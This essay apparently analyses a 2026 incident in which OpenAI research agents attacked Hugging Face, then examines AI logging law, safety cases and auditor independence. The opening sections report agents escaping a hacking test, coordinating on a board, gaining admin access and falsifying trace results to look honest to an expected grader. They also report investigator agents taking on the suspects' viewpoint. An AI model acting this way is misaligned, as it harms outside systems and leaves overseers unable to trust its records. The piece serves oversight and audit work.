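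For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym trace from the relevant week that mentioned the main board. METR then traced 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93. For another six it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither. METR concludes that its set includes the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the true share could be as low as about 95%, which is still a clear improvement over 30%.

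Many traces ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and in one case described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. It also caught them inventing differences between two datasets. METR noticed no deliberate lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed any. This is a possible common-cause failure, in which the same weakness affects both the behaviour and the check on it. A second analysis with another developer's model would have reduced this risk.

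### Falsified records in the traces

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 traces, or about 7%, contained results that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the automated search missed at least one known case, and METR can't rule out subtler falsification.

The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their traces to check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. Many had already worked out their flag by other means, so they looked for ways to make the trace appear honest. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Expecting one was enough to make agents try to falsify the record. Operators who introduce monitors that read traces should therefore expect more such attempts.

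METR did not notice the falsification until its third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed it, and only a follow-up led the team to run a dedicated search. Several kinds of evidence then exposed it:

- The recorded result did not fit the recorded command.
- The same trace contained the agent's preparations.
- The agent described the test in its reasoning, which OpenAI recorded separately from the results.
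- Other agents discussed the method on the message board and confirmed that it worked.

The reasoning was especially useful because METR found no sign that agents had tried to manipulate it. The message board was less reliable evidence because, by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20, agents had held administrator rights over the systems that stored it. METR found no successful deletions but did not examine traces from the final week. A tamper-evident log would not have solved the main problem, because the results were already false when the system recorded them.

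OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", which is hard to reconcile with these findings. METR found altered results in the traces OpenAI supplied, and believes that a grader reading traces would have used the same ones. OpenAI may have meant only attempts to edit past entries, which METR also believes failed, or it may have been describing different runs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it does not address the conflict. Until OpenAI explains the conflict, an auditor should assume that OpenAI's monitors can receive false results.

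This makes records outside OpenAI more important. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, relies on logs that the agents left on a code sandbox. JFrog's release notes, another outside source, list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, as Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. These sources confirm that the attack happened and roughly how far it went, but they can't confirm what the agents were thinking.

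### Would OpenAI's production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the behaviour. It offers four pieces of evidence.

| Guardrail | OpenAI's result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | They would have flagged the test's high-risk replies | Whether they can tell an escape from permitted hacking |
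| Production instructions and harness | Attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure "can drop" by a factor of more than 100 | The number of runs and the typical reduction |
| A second model that reviews risky tool calls | It would have flagged most dangerous actions in each tested run | The number of runs and the false-positive rate |
| The current reasoning monitor | It would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in | How OpenAI tested it, and the false-positive rate |

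The evidence about classifiers is the least informative. ExploitGym consists of hacking, so a classifier that blocks hacking would presumably flag obedient agents along with the ones that escaped. OpenAI switched the classifiers off because they would have stopped the test from running. The result for the production instructions is about prevention, since it measures how often agents misbehave, not whether anyone would notice.

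The claim about the reasoning monitor is the most relevant, because OpenAI now uses this monitor on the kind of run that went wrong. But OpenAI also writes that it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at catching the behaviours in this incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, catching the same incident shows that the tuning worked, but not how well the monitor would detect a failure nobody has studied yet. And a page helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, which didn't happen on June 27.

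Neither report describes an outsider repeating any of these tests. METR's agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, although METR says the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it doesn't say that those findings included the guardrail experiments.

A proper test would use the incident's traces and a much larger set of harmless ones. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 harmless agents in a week and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would have 200 false alarms to review, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. The false-positive rate therefore matters at least as much as the claim that the monitor would have caught this incident.

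### What investigators need

METR had published a proposal in July for investigating incidents like this one. METR's investigation covered much of what it had proposed but left out three questions: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. To answer the second, METR would have had to run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution, but a developer could keep a secured copy for investigators.

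Missing timestamps also complicated the investigation. The traces had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget. The investigators therefore estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against exact times for 20 actions. They needed the estimates to establish the order in which agents made and shared their discoveries. Recording a timestamp with each action would have avoided most of this work.

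Investigators may also need a model that can process attack data without blocking it. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety classifiers blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run itself, which also kept stolen credentials inside the company. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's classifiers until OpenAI gave it a version of the model without them. An organisation should arrange access to such a model before it has an incident.

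Repairs can erase evidence. OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory system offline on July 5 and says it preserved the storage. But it told METR that switching to a fresh system had erased all messages on the earlier board. METR saw only one trace from before the switch, so its account of how agents learned to cooperate begins almost two months after the first message. Both statements may be true if OpenAI kept the old storage but did not use it for METR's dataset. Investigators should ask for an inventory of what survives before agreeing on the scope of an investigation.

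Finally, investigators need freedom to look beyond the first explanation. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested its models were fixated on finding solutions to the test. METR's analysis suggests that the main aim was to learn how the grader worked. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment, about 60 were mainly trying to do this, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' traces. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the motives overlap. Still, someone who believed OpenAI's explanation would have had less reason to look for falsified records.

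### The promised fixes

OpenAI has promised stricter isolation, broader monitoring and a clearer procedure for handling alerts. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This allows up to an hour between detection and a pause, plus the time the monitor takes to notice the behaviour. On July 11, agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers, so a prompt notification could still have come too late to stop the sharing. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised worker to administrator access in several clusters, so a response within an hour would have prevented most of that spread.

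The change in the default decision seems more valuable than the speed. Staff needed a reason to stop the test on June 27, whereas the new procedure requires a reason to let a severely flagged activity continue. OpenAI is also writing rules that require staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents, which addresses the failure in late May.

OpenAI is still developing some of the fixes it lists under "Changes made", including tools for halting tests across the company. It is also still working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers a page.

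OpenAI plans to discourage misaligned behaviour during training as well, using models that score it. The experiments on reasoning monitors suggest that this could teach a model to hide the signs that monitors look for. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, but OpenAI's plan doesn't specify what the new scoring models will read, so an auditor should ask.

Neither August 26 report includes an outside check of these fixes. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee them, and METR's agreement excluded them. OpenAI does plan to test its controls with decoys and automatic probes, which are forms of planted fault. An outsider could verify the 30-minute goal by planting a boundary violation at an unannounced time and comparing that time with the times of the notification and the pause.

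OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one they had solved. This suggests that a good test would be to give agents a few impossible tasks in a sealed sandbox, let them run for a long time and check whether the monitor detects when they start looking for a way out.

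### What one case cannot show

The Hugging Face incident disproves some general claims, such as that an alert will lead someone to stop a dangerous test. Like other incidents, it can't show how often controls work. OpenAI's report mentions a few successes only because a failure followed them. On July 9, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another route. The same controls may have stopped thousands of other attempts for good, or hardly any.

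OpenAI has not published how many alerts the on-call staff received, which also makes it hard to judge their decision. If they received two alerts in June and dismissed one, the decision looks careless. If they received 500 port-sweep alerts from hacking tests and all but this one were harmless, almost anyone might have made the same decision, and the fault lies mainly with the detector.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures may mean that such behaviour was becoming more common, that developers had started looking for it, or that the first disclosure had made others easier. As with the 44 incidents in METR's earlier report, readers can't tell which without knowing how many runs each developer searched and what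 detector it used.

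## What laws and standards require of logs and safety mechanisms

METR could read traces of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed to share them. Other outsiders can't count on such an agreement, so it matters which records the law requires an operator to make, keep and hand over. The table compares five instruments on the points that matter most to someone checking a safety mechanism.

| Instrument | Events to record | Retention | Resistance to tampering | Measured detection performance | Who may see the evidence |
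|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Logs: at least six months. Technical documentation: ten years | Not mentioned in the logging articles | Tests against thresholds that the provider sets; no rates for safety mechanisms | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Evaluations, safeguards and serious incidents | Model documentation: ten years. Incident records: five years | No rule for logs | Safeguards must withstand attack; no fixed rate | The EU's AI Office and some outside evaluators |
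| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Redacted material: five years | No rule | Developers describe how they assess safeguards; no fixed rate | The public sees frameworks and reports; a state office sees incident reports |
| Singapore Consensus, auditability principle | Inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning | No period given | Yes | Not covered | Authorised parties, and users through an interface |
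| Auditability Card | Whatever the operator discloses | Not covered | The operator discloses a level from 0 to 3 | Not covered | Anyone can read the card, but the operator keeps the logs |

None of the five requires operators to publish a safety mechanism's sensitivity or false-positive rate. Only the last two deal directly with tampering, and both are voluntary.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

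The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. They would not normally apply to an agent that only handles office email. If the agent also ranked job applicants and emailed them the results, it would probably be high-risk, and the duties would fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

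The duties for recruitment systems were due to start in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the logging articles (12, 19 and 26).

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private firm that installs its hiring agent in November 2027 might never have to comply. However, firms often replace a system's underlying model, which would end the exemption if it counts as a significant change.

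The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out the main duty, which is that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specify these events further, so the provider must decide whether a blocked draft or a retry is relevant.

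The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input behind each match and the people who verified the result. A similar list for email gates would require the approver's name. But the biometric list covers only inputs that led to a match, so an auditor with only the required entries could look for false matches but couldn't count the matches the system missed.

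Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the agent emails a rejected applicant on 3 March and the firm keeps logs for the minimum period, the firm can delete the entry on 3 September. An applicant who first suspects discrimination in October would be too late to obtain it, though a regulator could argue that hiring records need a longer period. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a description of the gate can remain available for more than nine years after the logs of what it did are deleted.

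None of the three logging articles mentions tampering. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This may cover an intruder who edits the log, but it doesn't cover a firm that edits its own log.

The Act requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on sale, and to declare its accuracy in the instructions. For a hiring agent, accuracy would most likely mean how well it ranks applicants. The tests must also confirm that the system meets the Act's other requirements, including effective human oversight, so an authority could argue that the provider has to measure how often reviewers catch bad emails. But the Act doesn't specify that metric, and a provider could choose an easier one. Article 14 requires providers to enable human overseers to stay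 aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, but doesn't require anyone to measure that bias.

Competent authorities can obtain logs from the provider by making a reasoned request. The logging articles don't give rejected applicants or customers this right. In the Omnibus, the European Union gave its AI Office further powers over some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order operators to provide access and explanations and to retain any data it considers necessary, though a retention order can't recover logs they have already deleted.

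### Where EU law does look at performance

The Omnibus sets a stricter test for safeguards against child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. From 2 December 2026, it bans the sale of systems that can foreseeably generate either, unless they have adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, lists prompt guardrails and content classifiers among the possible safeguards. It counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.

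This comes much closer to a test of whether a safety mechanism works. The provider needs evidence about results, and would have a weak defence if it could show only that its classifier was switched on. The Omnibus still sets no maximum miss rate, and "sufficiently" leaves much room for argument.

Under an amendment to Article 25, if another company modifies a system in a way that makes it the new provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Information about failure modes would also be very useful to an auditor, but Article 25 requires the original provider to share it only with the new provider.

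### Rules for developers of the largest models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models that pose systemic risks. Providers can choose not to sign it, but they must still meet the underlying duties in the AI Act. Signatories document their evaluations and safeguards, and report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Before releasing a model, they must explain why they consider its risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

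California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, but must keep the redacted material for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

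Under SB 53, a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts as a critical incident if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These conditions could exclude many signals that matter to an auditor. For example, the falsified results in the ExploitGym traces might not qualify, because it is unclear whether they show a higher catastrophic risk.

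Reporting deadlines also start only once somebody notices the incident or determines that it happened. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has fewer incidents to report, and regulators may wrongly conclude that its models are safer. Planted faults would also help with this problem, because a regulator could compare how many faults testers planted with how many the developer detected.

### Technical standards

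Technical standards could provide more detailed rules, but much of this work is unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. The draft describes what logging systems should be able to do and how to structure the information. A European draft from the same period, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act, but only after the EU has listed the finished standard in its Official Journal.

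The Omnibus attributes part of the "heavier than expected" cost of compliance to delayed standards. It also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the logging and oversight articles. Those guidelines could clarify whether providers must record approvals and retries.

The US standards institute NIST has a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, with a section on the content, protection and retention of audit records. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI systems and plans to cover systems with several agents. The existing controls could help a firm protect its log from tampering, but protecting the log doesn't ensure that the gate it records is effective.

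RFC 9421, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2024, lets a program sign its web requests. ChatGPT Agent's signatures follow this standard. An investigator who has only the signed requests can't tell whether the agent also acted through another channel.

### Two sets of voluntary criteria

The auditability principle in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents goes further than Article 12. It calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the agents' records consistent.

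Article 12 requires automatic logging, but it doesn't mention tampering, and its only detailed list of fields is for biometric systems. It therefore supports only part of the companion report's claim that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive, though the report treats it as the most explicit legal example. The convergence seems to be mainly in voluntary guidance so far.

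The Auditability Card, proposed by Nian and colleagues, is a short disclosure form with six questions. The first five match their dimensions of auditability, and the sixth covers missing logs. A firm with a good logging system might fill it in like this:

| Question | Answer for the email gate |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Lookups, drafts, approvals and deliveries, with recipients and attachment fingerprints |
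| Which phases does the record cover? | Submission, blocking, retry, approval and sending, but not chat messages |
| Which policies can a program check? | Every delivery has an approval for the same recipient and attachment |
| Who can the record hold responsible? | The requesting employee, the agent and the approver |
| What protects the record? | Level 3: a signed hash chain, with the firm holding the key |
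| What happens if logs are missing? | The mail gateway can confirm deliveries but not approvals |

The card would help a customer compare products, because vague answers are easy to spot, and it would reveal the gap in chat messages. But the firm could answer all six questions truthfully even if its reviewers had never stopped a bad email. A seventh question, on how many planted faults the gate was tested on and how many it stopped, would fix much of this problem.

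Nian and colleagues suggest that agent frameworks could fill in part of the card automatically from their settings. This would leave somewhat less room for optimistic answers, though settings show only what the software should record. They acknowledge that nobody has yet used their framework to fully audit a deployed system. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the UK's 2026 toolkit for public-sector AI calls for logging that makes systems auditable but doesn't specify how much a log proves.

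### A gate that complies but doesn't work

Suppose the firm's reviewers approve nearly every draft without reading it, and the firm wants to comply as cheaply as possible.

Suppose a company records each draft, approval and delivery in an ordinary database to meet the AI Act's logging duties, and deletes the entries after six months. It trains reviewers about automation bias for an hour and gives them a stop button. The provider's tests confirm that the review gate displays at least 99% of drafts within two seconds. An authority could object that this metric doesn't measure oversight, and could demand evidence that the oversight is effective. But if nobody has planted bad drafts to test the reviewers, the log can't be used to tell which of its 50,000 approvals should have been refusals.

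The Code of Practice and SB 53 wouldn't apply to the firm, because it didn't develop the model. The model's developer could comply fully with both without knowing the gate exists.

If the firm also follows the Singapore principle, it will record the agent's reasoning and protect the log against tampering. An outsider can then be more confident that the 50,000 approvals are genuine, but still can't tell whether reviewers read the drafts. The completed Auditability Card doesn't show this either, so the firm can meet all these criteria without giving an outsider the evidence needed to judge the gate.

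*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the related criticism that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. The reason it gives is that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. On this reading, the firm would also have to record how reviewers exercised oversight, for example whether they opened an attachment or asked for changes.

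Such records would expose a reviewer who approves forty drafts in a minute, but not one who opens every attachment and doesn't recognise another customer's data. The paper's legal argument is also untested, since the duties don't apply until December 2027.

### Making the argument explicit with a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and railways use safety cases to justify their designs. The format lets a reader see which step of the argument each piece of evidence supports and which steps have no evidence.

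For the gate, the claim might be that fewer than 2% of emails containing another customer's data reach an outside recipient. The case could have four steps:

1. **Emails pass through the gate.** In a random sample of 300 deliveries, every one has a matching approval on the authorization server.
2. **Reviewers stop bad drafts.** They stopped all 300 planted drafts.
3. **Someone would notice a failure.** Testers stop the approval server and send emails around the gate at unannounced times, and measure how long staff take to respond.
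4. **The evidence is genuine.** An outside witness holds hashes of both servers' logs.

By the rule of three, the first step supports a bypass rate below about 1%, and the second supports a miss rate below about 1%. If $b$ is the share of bad emails that bypass the gate and $m$ is the share that reviewers miss, the share that gets out is

$$b + (1-b)\,m \le b + m,$$

which gives the limit of 2%. Each estimate has a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence in the combined limit is at least 90%, rather than 95%.

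Writing the argument down also shows that the sample in the first step estimates how often *all* emails bypass the gate, while the formula needs the rate for *bad* emails. The two rates may differ, because an agent is more likely to look for another route after a filter blocks its draft. The firm should therefore check every retry after a block, or make the gateway refuse unapproved emails, which would make the sample less important.

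A safety case can still mislead if its author starts from the conclusion and collects only supporting evidence. It should include the strongest known objections and state which result would make the operator withdraw the claim. The Code of Practice comes close to requiring this, since developers must identify when their reasoning would no longer hold.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea of a safety case to the training of frontier models. A convincing case for a training run would need evidence about the sandbox, the monitors and the staff who respond to alerts. The Hugging Face incident showed why evidence about staff matters, because they investigated the alert on June 27 but let the test continue.

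### Objections to stricter rules

The usual objection is cost. Designing realistic tests, investigating alarms and answering auditors could be expensive for a small firm, so it seems reasonable to vary the required amount of testing with the possible harm. The Omnibus already allows smaller companies to submit simplified technical documentation. The other costs are smaller. Basic logs are cheap to store. If the firm sends 2,000 external emails a day, five days a week, six months of records at two kilobytes each take up about half a gigabyte. Testing the reviewers with 300 planted drafts takes five hours, at a minute per draft.

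Data protection law overrides the six-month minimum for keeping logs, so a firm may have to delete some records earlier. Tests of a gate also raise privacy problems because they produce data about employees. A manager could fire a reviewer for a low score on planted drafts, which would give reviewers a reason to reject anything that looks suspicious, even if it is harmless. Publishing results for the whole team would give customers the information they need without exposing individuals.

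Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, and publishing a classifier's exact rules may help attackers. This is a good reason to restrict access to those rules, but not to withhold results. A company can report that reviewers stopped 285 of 300 planted drafts while revealing almost nothing about how the gate works. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the logs they obtain confidential, and California lets companies withhold redacted material from the public but requires them to keep it.

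The strongest objection to detailed standards is that they may be premature. A 2025 standard that relied on reasoning monitors would have lost some of its value with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is shorter and harder to monitor. Article 12 avoids this problem by specifying what logs are for instead of which fields they must contain, but an uninformative log can easily satisfy it. A better compromise would let operators choose their log formats and detectors but require them to report how many planted faults they tested with, how many they caught and how quickly. Those numbers would remain useful after the technology changed, provided testers kept updating the faults.

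## Who checks, and how independent the check is

An operator that tests its own system on planted faults may choose easy faults or leave bad results out of its report, so customers will want someone else to run the tests. But an outside auditor may not be fully independent either. It may need the operator's permission to publish, or it may use the same language model as the system it audits and miss the same faults.

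Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor and the audited system share, and who could have altered the evidence. The third point uses the grades described earlier for logs. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the audited system share |
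|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | Model and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
| 1 | The audited organisation, through a second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation, which the audited one hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI model and no route to the data |

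If either side keeps its components secret, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. A person who repeats a check by hand gets grade 3 for that check.

Suppose the firm with the office agent hires a consultancy, which has its own agent reread the emails in the vendor's ordinary log. Both agents run on the same model with the same tools. The grades are 2 for control, 0 for components and 1 for evidence, so the overall grade is 0. If hidden text in an attachment tricks the office agent into sending the attachment, the same text may trick the consultancy's agent into passing the email. A short program that compares deliveries with approvals would audit the emails better because it never interprets the attachment.

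### The cost of shared blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability $p$. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, so that each reviewer's score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The correlation between the two scores is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - p^2}{p(1-p)},$$

which rearranges to

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults ($p = 0.10$) and their misses are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), they both miss 1% of faults. At $r = 0.44$ they both miss $0.01 + 0.44 \times 0.09$, or about 5%. At $r = 1$ they both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. When $r = 0$, the second reviewer catches 90% of the faults that got past the first, but when $r = 0.44$, that falls to about half.

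Reviewers can share blind spots even when they share no components. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written separately from the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The same correlation limits what a panel can add. The average of $n$ reviewers' scores has variance $\frac{p(1-p)}{n}[1+(n-1)r]$. Setting this equal to the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ unrelated reviewers gives

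$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

A study of nine language-model judges from seven model families found that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander used this result to calculate a correlation of $r = 0.44$ between the judges ($9/4.52 \approx 2$). At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The judges in the study scored text rather than auditing agents, so the correlation between auditors could be quite different.

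The two opinions describe how precise the panel's average is, not how likely at least one member is to catch a fault. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that very different panels can have the same correlation between pairs. If about 4.6% of faults fool every reviewer, nine reviewers would still all miss them. If faults instead range from easy to hard, all nine might miss only 0.9%. Two reviewers would both miss 5% in either case. Telling these cases apart requires testing panels of at least three reviewers on the same planted faults.

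### Calculated success rates

Ghanem and Al-Bander then imagine an agent that checks invoices, and calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. They consider four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, a log that an operator has rewritten, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditor's agent. The table gives each audit's lowest success rate across the four kinds.

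| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Lowest grade | Calculated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, separate components, attested logs | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
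| Outside firm, another vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, separate components, attested logs | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated every percentage from values they chose, without running the audits. They assumed, for instance, a 60% chance that an internal team reports what its agent finds and a 90% chance that an outside firm does. They calculate that the internal team with the same model family succeeds on 5.9% of the faults that leave a record it can read, but plausible changes to two of the chosen values move this figure between 2.0% and 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors find for themselves. The percentages are useful for seeing how the three grades interact, but they shouldn't be quoted as forecasts.

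Using the lowest grade as the overall grade makes sense if someone wants an undeserved clean report, because that person has to defeat only one part of the audit. The regulator's auditor in the table has excellent independence and tools, but would miss a rewritten log. Averaging the auditor's grades of 3, 3 and 1 would hide this weakness. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated the calculated worst case in 92% of combinations, while the lowest grade overstated it in 27%.

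The lowest grade works less well as a pass mark. The internal team with separate components does better than the outside firm graded 2, 2, 2, even though the team's overall grade is lower. Nobody has calibrated the three scales against each other, so a 2 for control may be worth much more or less than a 2 for components. And if the main danger is an unnoticed bug rather than a cover-up, an honest internal team with good tools may be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede most of this and want auditors to publish all three grades. That seems right, with the lowest grade showing where to look first.

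### How deep an audit goes

An auditor can be independent and still have little access to what it audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
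|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Very little: the auditor mostly takes the company's word | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Can reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but not a determined cover-up | Early to mid-2026 |
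| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision or interview anyone relevant | Can reveal most concealment, unless the company has compromised the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs throughout, unannounced inspections by several teams | Can reveal deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Possibly late 2027 |

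Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, at least $1 million for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Several contributors work for organisations that would do this auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for it.

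The levels matter because an auditor's correct conclusion about one system may be wrong for the company as a whole. A public product may be well controlled while an internal model has weaker safeguards. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June would have revealed little about the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An accurate audit can also become outdated when the product changes. If the office firm gives its agent a chat tool a week after the audit, the findings about email no longer cover every route out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

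### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators.

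OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes many of the terms but doesn't say who pays for the work.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, safeguards, training and the decisions around them | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the deal |
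| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Not stated | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated, but METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Not stated |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Not stated | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
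| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not stated | Goodfire publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Accenture gets grade 2 for control because it is a separate organisation that Anthropic pays. The scale is coarse, so an auditor with no other business with Anthropic would get the same grade. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, Accenture already has a multiyear partnership with Anthropic to deploy AI at other companies, which includes training a group of 30,000 people on Claude. It also sells a security product that runs on Claude. A damning report on Anthropic's models could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

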